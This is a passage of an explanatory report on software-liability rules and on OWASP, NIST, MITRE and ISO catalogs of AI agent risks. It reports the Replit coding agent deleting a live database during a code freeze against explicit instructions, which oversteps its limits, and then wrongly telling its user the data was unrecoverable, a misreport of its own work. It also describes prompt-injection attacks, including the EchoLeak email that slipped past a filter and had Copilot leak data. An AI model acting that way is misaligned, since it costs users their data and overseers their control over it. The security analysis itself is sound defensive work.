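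Cloud providers face a firmer rule from FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP changed the date to 7 December 2026. Providers that still don't follow the rules after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. The rules also require providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that attackers can't, which is stricter than CISA's rule.

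In January 2009, just after MITRE and SANS published the first CWE Top 25, New York State planned to make software vendors document how they had dealt with each listed weakness, according to Route Fifty's *New York adds security requirement to software contracts* (2009). A year later, SANS was helping to turn the state's draft into standard contract language for other buyers. Alan Paller, SANS's research director, told Washington Technology that the aim was to make vendors fix errors before delivery (*Security agencies release Top 25 programming errors*, 2010).

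Dark Reading's *Proposal would hold software developers accountable for security bugs* quotes a clause from the draft that begins by asking for a threat assessment and an analysis that includes "the current list" of the Top 25 errors. This demands less than the article's own description, which says the draft binds vendors to deliver software free of those errors. A vendor could do the analysis thoroughly and still deliver a program with an SQL injection flaw. Referring to the "current" list kept the clause up to date, but it also meant that anyone revising the Top 25 would be changing the vendors' obligations.

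In a message that Wall (2011) quoted on a secure coding mailing list, James Manico said that New York's procurement office and others had based contracts on OWASP's free legal templates for years. These accounts describe what the clauses were meant to do but do not measure whether the software improved.

The federal government later required companies that sold it software to attest, under a 2021 executive order, that they followed certain secure development practices. A false statement could make them liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Another order at the end of the Biden administration would have required evidence, but the Trump administration revoked much of that order in June 2025.

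### Regulators and known flaws

In March 2017 the US government warned companies about CVE-2017-5638, a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites. The credit bureau Equifax received the warning, and its security team ordered staff to patch every affected system within 48 hours. According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, nobody checked that they had done so. Attackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people, and Equifax did not discover the breach until July.

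Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the FTC, another federal agency and the states. No law required it to patch flaws that had CVE identifiers. The FTC relied on its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices, and the public warning about the unpatched flaw helped to show that Equifax had known about the danger and had time to deal with it.

In December 2021 a flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that programs use to keep records of their activity. The next month the FTC cited the Equifax case in a warning that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against Log4j "or similar known vulnerabilities in the future." Fixing Log4j took a lot of work even for organizations that nobody had attacked. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites a review reporting that one federal agency spent 33,000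 hours on it.

Because Equifax settled, no court decided whether failing to fix a known flaw is unlawful in itself. Musser writes that the FTC has insisted on fairly consistent minimum practices in its settlements, but that its authority over cybersecurity remains in doubt. A federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that poor security can be an unfair practice. In 2024 a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue the software company SolarWinds over misleading statements about its security, but rejected the claim that existing statutes required particular security measures.

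### European duties

The European Union has gone further by writing duties about known flaws into its product law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software or connect to a network. From 11 December 2027, any such product that a manufacturer places on the EU market must come "without known exploitable vulnerabilities." The Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions, so a flaw that can be exploited only in a laboratory would not count.

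The reporting duty in Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. Manufacturers that break either duty risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

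Neither duty depends on a particular catalog. A manufacturer that knows about a flaw has to act on it even if the flaw has no CVE identifier. A listing in CVE or KEV will be useful mainly as evidence that the manufacturer knew, since it could hardly claim not to know about a flaw in its own product that had been in KEV for a year.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from manufacturers for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, except for free software that people develop or supply outside a business. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts consider security requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't use contract terms to avoid liability, and it can't avoid liability because a hacker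 also helped cause the damage.

The Cyber Resilience Act may also make claims under the Directive easier to prove. The Directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. From December 2027, shipping a product with a known exploitable flaw may break such a requirement, in which case the claimant would not have to explain the flaw to a judge. Courts have not yet decided how broadly this presumption applies.

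The Directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, and a leak of personal data is not by itself grounds for a claim. The MOVEit attackers mostly stole files from organizations, so most of their victims would have had no claim under the Directive.

### Dempsey's floor

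Dark Reading's *Software Security* reports that by 2024 the maker of MOVEit had avoided liability in the United States for its customers' losses, though it faced a class action for negligence and breach of contract. Two rules usually protect software companies. The economic loss rule stops people from suing over carelessness that costs them only money, and courts normally enforce licenses in which vendors disclaim responsibility. Musser found that claims over software flaws have mostly gone forward only where someone was physically hurt, for example when a faulty heart monitor burned a patient's heart.

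In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to propose a cybersecurity strategy, recommended making the companies that assemble software liable for attacks through known flaws they had not patched. In 2023 the White House also called for software liability, along with a "safe harbor" that would protect vendors that followed a set of practices. Congress has passed neither proposal. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveys 123 articles on the subject.

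The proposal that relies most on the catalogs comes from Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law. In *Standards for Software Liability*, he argues that every legal theory leads to the question of how buggy is too buggy. Juries would take decades to settle this, because a verdict on one product does not establish what other companies must do. Codes for other products are precise, such as the requirement that a lawn mower's blade stop within three seconds.

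Pell and Dempsey (2024), in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, a podcast interview, go through the three parts of the proposal:

1. **The floor.** CISA would pick out the most clear-cut mistakes from CWE, perhaps a few dozen, such as default passwords and buffer overflows. A vendor whose product contained one would be almost automatically liable for the resulting harm.
2. **Other flaws.** Courts would ask, as they do for cars and toasters, whether the vendor had rejected a reasonable and safer design.
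3. **The safe harbor.** A vendor that had followed good development practices would not be liable for flaws that were hard to detect.

Good process would not excuse a vendor for failing to meet the minimum standard. Dempsey distrusts process as a test of security because a vendor can largely set the test itself. Under NIST's framework for secure development, for instance, developers identify their risks and then address them, so a developer that underestimates the risks can comply with a weak program. Vendors would be liable only if somebody exploited the flaw and caused damage, a limit meant to discourage people from searching for flaws just to sue over them.

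Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023), in *Shields Up For Software*, had proposed a similar combination of automatic liability for listed bad practices and immunity for good ones. Their proposal would give vendors three years to bring older code up to the standard.

So far, only contracts and orders to government agencies have used the catalogs to directly set what organizations must do. The catalogs' role in liability law is still mostly proposed.

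| Rule | Status | What a catalog decides |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-card scans | Binding by contract | A CVSS score of 4.0 or higher fails the scan |
| US federal deadlines | Binding on civilian agencies | KEV listing is one of four factors |
| FTC cases | Binding law with a general standard | Nothing directly, but a listing can help prove that a company knew |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duty in force, ban on known exploitable flaws from December 2027 | Nothing directly, but a listing can help prove that a manufacturer knew |
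| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Solarium Commission's liability rule | Proposed in 2020 | Publicly listed flaws would be the clearest cases |
| Dempsey's floor | Proposed in 2024 | Selected CWE entries would create liability |

### Would a list make a good floor?

Lists lag behind the technology, and Dempsey accepts that no list can include every defect. The reasonable-design test is meant to cover the rest. He also points out that the worst mistakes change slowly. *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2025) counts 15 weaknesses that were on every CWE Top 25 from 2019 to 2023. This slowness is an advantage when a list sets a minimum legal standard, since programmers have had plenty of time to learn how to avoid these weaknesses.

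But a floor should not be tied directly to the Top 25. Improper privilege management fell off the 2025 list because MITRE changed its counting method, and under a contract clause like New York's, that change would also have altered vendors' duties. Dempsey's plan avoids this by having CISA choose entries through a formal public process. That process could be slow, so Bambauer and Teplinsky want yearly updates and a power to make emergency additions.

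Jeff Williams, who helped create the first OWASP Top 10, objects on more basic grounds. He says in Resilient Cyber's *Software* that every type of vulnerability ranges from completely obvious cases to "insanely complex" ones, and that he finds it hard to blame a developer for the complex ones. A vulnerability's class identifies the kind of mistake, not how hard it was to notice. A commenter on Schneier (2024), *On Software Liabilities*, made the related point that understanding a defect does not mean being able to find every instance of it.

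Dempsey's best reply is that vendors often don't need to find each instance. Prepared statements prevent SQL injection wherever programmers use them, and Google has nearly eliminated SQL injection and cross-site scripting from software built on foundations that keep untrusted text separate from code. The reply is weaker for some other classes, such as memory errors. Rust and similar languages prevent most of them, but researchers at Google and Apple have concluded that rewriting their existing code in these languages on a large scale is impractical. A reasonable floor would therefore start with weaknesses that a vendor can eliminate as a class at an acceptable cost, and many memory errors in old programs would have to wait.

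Customers also contribute to breaches by ignoring patches or choosing bad settings. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who has long supported software liability, answers that courts already divide the blame for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and road designers. They could do the same for software, but this would bring back some of the case-by-case litigation that Dempsey wants to avoid.

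Lists can also encourage companies to do only what is needed to tick the boxes. When the Trump administration revoked the Biden rules for contractors, it complained that they put "compliance checklists over genuine security investments." This criticism applies more to the safe harbor than to the floor, because a vendor can hold the required meetings and file the required documents without making its product safer, but it can't use paperwork to remove a default password. Bambauer and Teplinsky acknowledge that vendors might do nothing beyond what the safe harbor requires, and they suggest making its requirements strict and paying vendors that do more. They also warn that vendors could overinvest in a strict requirement aimed at the wrong problem and neglect other protections, in which case these measures may not help.

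Companies often help write the lists they would have to follow. Dempsey expects the industry to try to weaken the minimum requirements and hopes that CISA would resist. He points to the electricity industry, which drafts its own security standards but needs a federal regulator to approve them. OWASP's 2017 draft showed the opposite danger, that a vendor might get its own product category onto a list. Giving a government agency the final say reduces both risks, but vendors can still lobby the agency.

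Software vendors could also influence which flaws count as known. A vendor usually decides first whether a report about its own product deserves a CVE number. If liability depended on having a number, the vendor would have a new reason to refuse one. The Cyber Resilience Act partly avoids this problem because its duties do not depend on a number.

Musser objects to basing liability on vulnerabilities at all. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to accounting software made by Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company that could probably have done little to stop them. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shut down computers around the world. Each incident cost roughly $10 billion. Most liability proposals could make Linkos pay but not CrowdStrike, because nobody had exploited CrowdStrike's mistake. Such proposals would also reward vendors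 for rushing out badly tested patches, since vendors would pay for security flaws they left open but not for the damage a bad patch caused.

Musser would instead make developers liable for all kinds of serious errors, but only to customers who have a contract with them or something close to one, much as accountants are liable to their clients. This would cover the customers whose computers CrowdStrike's update disabled. It would do less for many victims of the MOVEit attacks, who had never heard of the software a hospital or employer used to store their data.

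Musser also doubts that anyone can always say what counts as a vulnerability. Some bugs become exploitable only in a particular setup or after somebody invents a new attack. AI systems make the question harder. If a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign, the car has clearly failed, but the person who placed the tape has not broken through any security barrier. Under a law that covered only vulnerabilities, the manufacturer's liability might depend on whether a court called the tape an attack.

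## What OWASP, NIST, ISO and MITRE list as agent risks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists evasion attacks as NISTAML.022. In an evasion attack, someone alters what a model sees or reads so that the model gets it wrong. The catalog mentions altered stop signs that models mistook for speed limit signs. Tape on a stop sign would be hard to record in CVE, but it fits this entry.

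OWASP, NIST, MITRE and ISO all publish documents that companies use to manage AI agents, but their entries are different kinds of things. OWASP lists risks, NIST lists attacks, MITRE lists techniques that attackers use, and ISO lists duties for a company's management.

### OWASP: from fifteen threats to ten risks

OWASP's first catalog for agents was *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, published in February 2025. It uses threat modeling, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail or be attacked. Here they ask whether the agent plans its own steps, remembers things between sessions, uses tools or works with other agents, and the answers lead to 15 threats. One is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later relies on. In another, an attacker sends a human supervisor so many requests for approval that the supervisor stops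 reading them carefully.

OWASP followed this with the shorter ASI Top 10, dated 9 December 2025 and titled for 2026. The table explains each entry with an example from an office where a worker's agent reads and sends email.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | A stranger's email tells the agent to forward passwords |
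| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | The agent deletes a month of mail when asked to tidy up |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with access that it should not have for the task | A junior employee's request runs with a manager's permissions |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other component from outside is malicious or altered | A calendar add-on secretly copies every appointment |
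| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run | A spreadsheet contains text that the agent turns into a command |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later decisions | The agent remembers a fraudster's bank account as a supplier's |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or reads messages between agents | A fake message from the "finance agent" approves a payment |
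| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A wrong price passes from the ordering agent to the billing agent |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust the agent too much and approve something harmful | The agent's confident summary hides a dangerous contract term |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting | The agent goes on sending reports after its project has ended |

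The names are not completely settled even within OWASP. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) called the first entry "Agent Behavior Hijacking."

The ten entries also describe different stages of a failure. Goal hijacking is something an attacker does, a poisoned memory is a condition the attack leaves behind, and a cascade is what may follow. Steve Christey's PLOVER separated these stages in 2006. The stranger's email could fall under the first three entries at once, since it changes the agent's goal, makes it misuse the mail tool and relies on the worker's permissions. Mixing stages, as OWASP does, is easier to defend in a short list meant to start a discussion than in a catalog meant for counting.

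Some entries don't require an attacker. An agent may misuse a tool because its instructions were ambiguous, and a cascading failure can start with an ordinary mistake. A company can therefore use the list to discuss an assistant that deletes the wrong messages.

### How OWASP chose the ten

OWASP says contributors spent more than a year researching, reviewing and refining its list. They included security researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology companies. A review board then evaluated the list, with members from bodies including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

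The announcement calls the guidance "data-driven" but gives no counts or formula. This makes the selection more like the 2009 CWE Top 25, which relied on experts, than today's version, which outsiders can recalculate from public records. OWASP had little choice in 2025, when few companies had run agents long enough to have a record of failures. But nobody outside the project can check how close an eleventh risk came to making the list.

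Companies that sell security products played a large part in OWASP's list. Keren Katz, who co-led it, works for Tenable. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Zenity contributed supporting comments to the announcement, and the company HUMAN used its comment to recommend its own product, AgenticTrust. OWASP also publishes a quarterly map of commercial and open-source tools for securing agents.

The dispute over the 2017 web Top 10 began with similar commercial interests, but the disputed entry, "Insufficient Attack Protection", described the lack of a type of product, while each agent entry describes something that can go wrong. A vendor may still benefit from how an entry is worded, and the list of contributors can't show whether any vendor influenced the wording.

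The ASI Top 10 has had only one edition. OWASP will probably revise it about as often as it has revised its older Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications, which it published in 2023 and followed with new editions for 2025 and 2026.

### The list for language models and a standard for controls

The LLM list covers applications in which a model may do no more than answer questions, such as a chatbot on a shop's website. The agent list covers systems that also plan, remember and pass work to one another. The lists overlap because the LLM list includes "Excessive Agency," which means giving an application more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires. That entry ranked sixth in the 2025 edition and now ranks third.

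OWASP (2026) announced the latest LLM list on 2 September, after testing the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. It extended the list's mappings to NIST's catalog, MITRE's ATLAS, CWE and the ASI Top 10. A separate GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk links OWASP's guidance to other security and compliance frameworks.

OWASP is developing more lists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an Agentic Skills Top 10 that was still in OWASP's incubator, where new projects begin. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a particular job. The paper compares AI threats with what insurers say they cover. It gives each of the ten ASI entries its own row and adds rows for threats missing from the ASI list, including AI worms, which are malicious prompts that spread from one agent to another.

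OWASP also announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP says the standard moves its guidance toward "practical runtime enforcement," which means controls that act while an agent is running. Such a control could inspect every email the office worker's agent tries to send and block any that would carry a password out of the company, even if the model was following the stranger's instructions.

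Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM project, argues that security should assume an AI system will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should limit what the system can reach and do. The case for prepared statements is similar, since they work without the database having to recognize an attack. Unlike a prepared statement, though, a control on an agent needs a rule about which actions the business accepts. If the rule is too loose, the passwords leak, and if it is too strict, the agent can't do its job.

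The ASI Top 10 tells a company what might go wrong, and a control standard tells its engineers how to stop some of it.

### NIST: a taxonomy of attacks

NIST published the first edition of its attack taxonomy in January 2024 and a second in March 2025. The second covers predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by five features:

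- the type of AI system
- the stage of the system's life at which the attacker strikes
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge of how the system learns

The 2025 edition added an index that numbers 23 attacks so that people can refer to them precisely. It groups them under five headings. Four headings describe what the attacker violates: the system's availability, its integrity, people's privacy, or the limits on how people may use it. The fifth, supply chain attacks, describes how the attacker gets into the system.

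The stranger's email is an example of indirect prompt injection, which NIST numbers NISTAML.015 and distinguishes from attacks typed directly to the model. NIST lists it under privacy because an email like this one steals passwords, and also under availability and integrity because a similar email could stop an agent from working or make it give false answers.

The numbering is inconsistent. Prompt injection has one number, NISTAML.018, under four of the five headings, while model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has a different number under each of the three headings where it appears. A researcher counting reports by number could total the prompt injections but would learn nothing about what the attackers wanted. The numbers for model poisoning would reveal more about the attackers' aims, but to get a total the researcher would have to know that all three refer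 to one method.

Bishop and Bailey wanted a taxonomy to put each flaw in a single category. NIST's taxonomy does not attempt this, so it describes attacks that serve several aims more realistically but is less suitable for calculating totals.

NIST chose the attacks by reviewing the research literature, talking with experts and doing its own research. It doesn't rank the attacks or estimate how common they are, and it describes the terminology as a starting point. Following the guidance is voluntary.

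The 2025 report excludes failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw, so it doesn't cover the assistant that deletes the wrong correspondence. NIST covers some of these failures in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with NSA and CISA. It gives ten voluntary practices for preparing for, responding to and reporting incidents in which agents act in ways that nobody, including an attacker, instructed. The practices apply mainly to organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

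### The November 2026 draft

Agents took up less than a page of the 2025 taxonomy but are the main subject of the next edition, SP 2400-102, which NIST released as a draft on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks against agent systems and ways to reduce them, and adds an index of agent attacks beside the existing index. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the entries may still change.

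The official page for the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), lists five authors, all of whom worked on the 2025 edition. They come from NIST, Northeastern University, the AI company ElevenLabs and Britain's AI Security Institute. The team is much smaller than OWASP's and overlaps with it. Apostol Vassilev, the first author, publicly endorsed the ASI Top 10, as did Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who helped write the 2025 taxonomy.

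The gaps between editions have been 14 months and, if the draft counts as the next edition, about 20 months. Corrections can take almost as long. NIST's page for the second edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), shows that NIST replaced the file within weeks to update author affiliations and improve figure descriptions. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the first page of the index but left the correction for a future revision. An error in an index matters more than one in the text because other people copy numbers from the index into their own documents.

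NIST is also working on standards for agents, and in January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) set aside problems that agents share with other software, such as memory errors, and asked about risks that come from having a model inside the system. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reports that more than 80 organizations and individuals sent substantive comments.

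The following month NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. Part of this work concerns identity, or how a computer can tell which agent is making a request and for whom. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series, addresses that question. The identity work is relevant to the risk OWASP lists as ASI03, but it would produce a method for controlling access rather than another catalog of risks.

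### Why NIST now writes "SI"

NIST's new draft uses "SI," for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI," but the technology it covers has not changed. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence." NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence*, says the agency is updating its communications as the order directs.

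The order defines superintelligence (SI) much more broadly than the ordinary sense of an intelligence far beyond any human's. Its definition, which NIST quotes, covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, except where the law provides otherwise. A spam filter can therefore count as SI, and an "SI agent" in NIST's documents is the same thing as an AI agent elsewhere.

The definition may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November. If lawmakers or agencies adopt a narrower definition, documents that use the term could cover fewer systems without anyone editing them.

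For now the practical effects are small but irritating. A search of NIST's new publications for "AI agents" may miss the ones that say "SI agents," and the taxonomy has moved from the AI 100-2 series to SP 2400-102. The NIST center that tests advanced models was the US AI Safety Institute in March 2025, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

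The attack numbers are better protected because they begin with NISTAML, for adversarial machine learning, so NIST can keep them through a change from AI to SI. Similarly, CVE numbers have lasted partly because they contain no description that could go out of date.

### MITRE ATLAS: what an attacker does, step by step

MITRE runs ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) separately from CVE and CWE. ATLAS is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of how attackers behave inside ordinary computer networks. MITRE, Microsoft and other organizations released its predecessor in 2020.

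ATLAS has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some point in an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it. A technique can serve more than one tactic, and some techniques divide into more specific ones. Leung and colleagues cite version 5.1.0, from November 2025, which had 16 tactics and 84 techniques.

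The ATLAS tactics roughly follow the order of an attack, so defenders can use them to describe an incident from beginning to end. The stranger first writes the malicious instruction, which counts as preparation. When the model reads the email and follows the instruction, the technique is prompt injection, under the tactic Execution. The agent then sends the passwords through its own mail tool, a technique named Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Deleting the email helps the attacker avoid notice, which is the purpose of the tactic Defense Evasion.

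This is useful because a defender can stop the attack at any of these steps. A company that can't stop its model from obeying the email may still be able to block the outgoing message or keep a copy of the deleted one. OWASP's ASI01 identifies the problem with the goal, but a team investigating an incident also needs to know the steps that followed.

MITRE added a group of agent techniques in late 2025 with help from Zenity, a company that secures agents and also supports OWASP's lists. Besides the exfiltration technique, they include:

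- **AI Agent Context Poisoning**, in which the attacker plants content in the agent's memory or conversation to influence what it does later
- **Modify AI Agent Configuration**, in which the attacker changes the agent's settings so that the harmful behavior continues
- **Credentials from AI Agent Configuration**, in which the attacker finds passwords or access keys stored in those settings

ATLAS accepts techniques from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security researchers, and publishes case studies of both. Outsiders can propose additions, and MITRE decides what to include. Accepting demonstrations lets MITRE list techniques before criminals use them, which matters when agents are new. But a technique's presence in ATLAS is therefore no evidence that it is common, and ATLAS doesn't rank techniques by how often attackers use them.

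MITRE numbers its ATLAS releases and can add techniques several times a year, without waiting for a new edition of the whole catalog. ATLAS can therefore cover new attacks sooner than NIST's taxonomy can. But a company that labeled its incidents under one version has to check which techniques MITRE has since renamed, moved or divided.

ATLAS and the 2025 NIST taxonomy both describe what attackers do, so neither has a natural place for an agent that causes harm while everyone involved is trying to use it properly.

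### ISO: duties for managers

ISO does not appear to have published a list of agent risks. Companies usually cite ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks by which an organization controls its use of AI.

A company that follows the standard has to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and decide how to treat those risks. It also has to assess how those systems could affect individuals and society. It then audits its own work, and its senior managers review the results and correct what went wrong.

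An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. The company compares its plans with these controls and must justify leaving any out. Independent auditors can certify that the company meets the standard. Another annex suggests possible sources of risk, including the level of automation and the complexity of the environment, for the company to consider in its own assessment.

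ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't list malicious email as a risk to the agent that reads the office worker's mail, but the company's risk assessment should find the danger, and its managers should decide what to do about it. If the company bases that assessment on the ASI Top 10, the two documents work well together, because OWASP lists the risks and ISO requires someone to deal with them.

If the assessment misses prompt injection, the company may still have the policies and audits that the standard requires. A good auditor might notice the omission, but the standard doesn't require the auditor to look for that attack. This is close to Jim Dempsey's objection to judging software vendors by their process. But the standard is also less likely to become outdated when attackers invent something new, because the company chooses which risks to include.

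ISO has covered agents and AI security in other documents. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defined an AI agent in 2022 as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. That definition is broad enough to include fairly simple robots that use no language model. A security committee has been preparing ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems, which was still a draft in 2025. It is the nearest ISO equivalent to NIST's taxonomy, though it covers AI systems in general.

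National standards bodies propose and vote on ISO's documents, and experts from companies, universities and governments do much of the drafting. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO reviews a published standard at least every five years. This slow process gives many countries a say, and it suits management standards better than lists of attacks, which may change within months.

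None of the four documents names individual flaws, as CVE does, or scores them, as CVSS does. OWASP's is the only ranked list. MITRE's and NIST's catalogs are closest to CWE, but they classify what attackers do rather than mistakes in building software. ISO/IEC 42001 does not match any of the four older kinds.

| Document | What an entry is | How the publisher selects entries | Revision | Nearest older kind of catalog |
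|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, ASI Top 10 | A risk, with or without an attacker | Judgment of more than 100 contributors and a review board | One edition so far; the related LLM list has had three since 2023 | Ranked list |
| NIST, attack taxonomy | An attack, under the property it violates | Literature review, expert advice and public comment | Editions in January 2024 and March 2025, draft in November 2026 | Classes, but of attacks |
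| MITRE, ATLAS | A technique, under the attacker's aim at that step | Real attacks and realistic demonstrations | Numbered releases, as often as several times a year | Classes, but of attackers' actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A duty or control for an organization | Drafting by experts and votes by national bodies | Review at least every five years | None |

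## Can agent failures be named, classed and scored like software flaws?

Two incidents from the summer of 2025 test whether the methods of CVE, CWE and CVSS work for agents. In one, an outsider's email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak data. In the other, a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, with no attacker involved.

### The email that made Copilot leak data

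Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a worker's email, files and chats by searching them for relevant passages and giving these to a language model with the question. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this by sending the worker an email. They called the attack EchoLeak.

The email's instructions were worded as advice to a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection did not recognize them. When the worker later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the web address of an image. The worker's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the worker having to open the email.

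Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers and published a CVE record on 11 June 2025. The record, shown in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has the usual fields, but the affected-version field contains only a dash, and a tag marks the product as available only as a hosted service. Copilot's customers, unlike MOVEit's, had no version to check and nothing to install.

Customers therefore can't act on some of the data attached to the record. For example, on 16 November 2026 EPSS still estimated a 7 percent chance that somebody would try to exploit the flaw within 30 days, higher than for 94 percent of flaws.

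Microsoft and NVD also scored the flaw differently under CVSS version 3.1.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction | Network, Low, None, None | The same |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3, Critical | 7.5, High |

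Microsoft's scoring of the flaw differs from NVD's in two ways, and the flaw is rated Critical only with both. Changing only Scope gives 8.6, and adding only the harm to integrity gives 8.2, which are both in the High band.

Both analysts agreed that the attack needs no user interaction, but it worked only after the worker asked Copilot a question. An analyst could reasonably count that as interaction, as FIRST does a visit to an infected web page. With that change, NVD's answers would produce a score of 6.5, which is Medium.

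People also disagree over Scope and User Interaction when they score ordinary software flaws, so the disagreement over EchoLeak is weak evidence that AI makes scoring harder. EchoLeak is better evidence that the existing system can name and score an agent failure when an attacker takes data from an identifiable product.

### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to make changes without permission. But the agent ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, though Lemkin later restored it.

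Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from those that serve real users, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The deletion does not appear to have a CVE number. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness that "can be exploited," with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The deletion caused harm, but nobody exploited anything. The definition also includes conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The freeze could, at a stretch, count as such a policy, although Lemkin's instruction was a rule for managing a project rather than for keeping intruders out.

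A flaw in the product around the agent is easier to name. Replit gave an agent that was still building an application access to a live database. An attacker who gained control of the agent could have used the same access, and the CVE rules recommend treating default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities. A CVE record could describe that missing barrier, but it would not describe the agent acting against a plain instruction, which is what alarmed Lemkin.

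US agencies now have a definition that fits this case much better. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "SI control incident," where SI is the US government's new name for AI. The agencies reserve it for events that meet three conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them.
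- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or to keep humans in charge.

The deletion meets all three conditions because it was significant, nobody asked for it, and it broke a freeze that limited the agent's task. EchoLeak fails the second condition because the agencies treat actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection as instructed. Forwarding a confidential file to a stranger can therefore count as a control incident when no attacker is involved, but not when an adversarial prompt injection caused it.

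According to the agencies, the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A control incident may also be unrelated to computer security, for example if an agent makes payments that nobody authorized.

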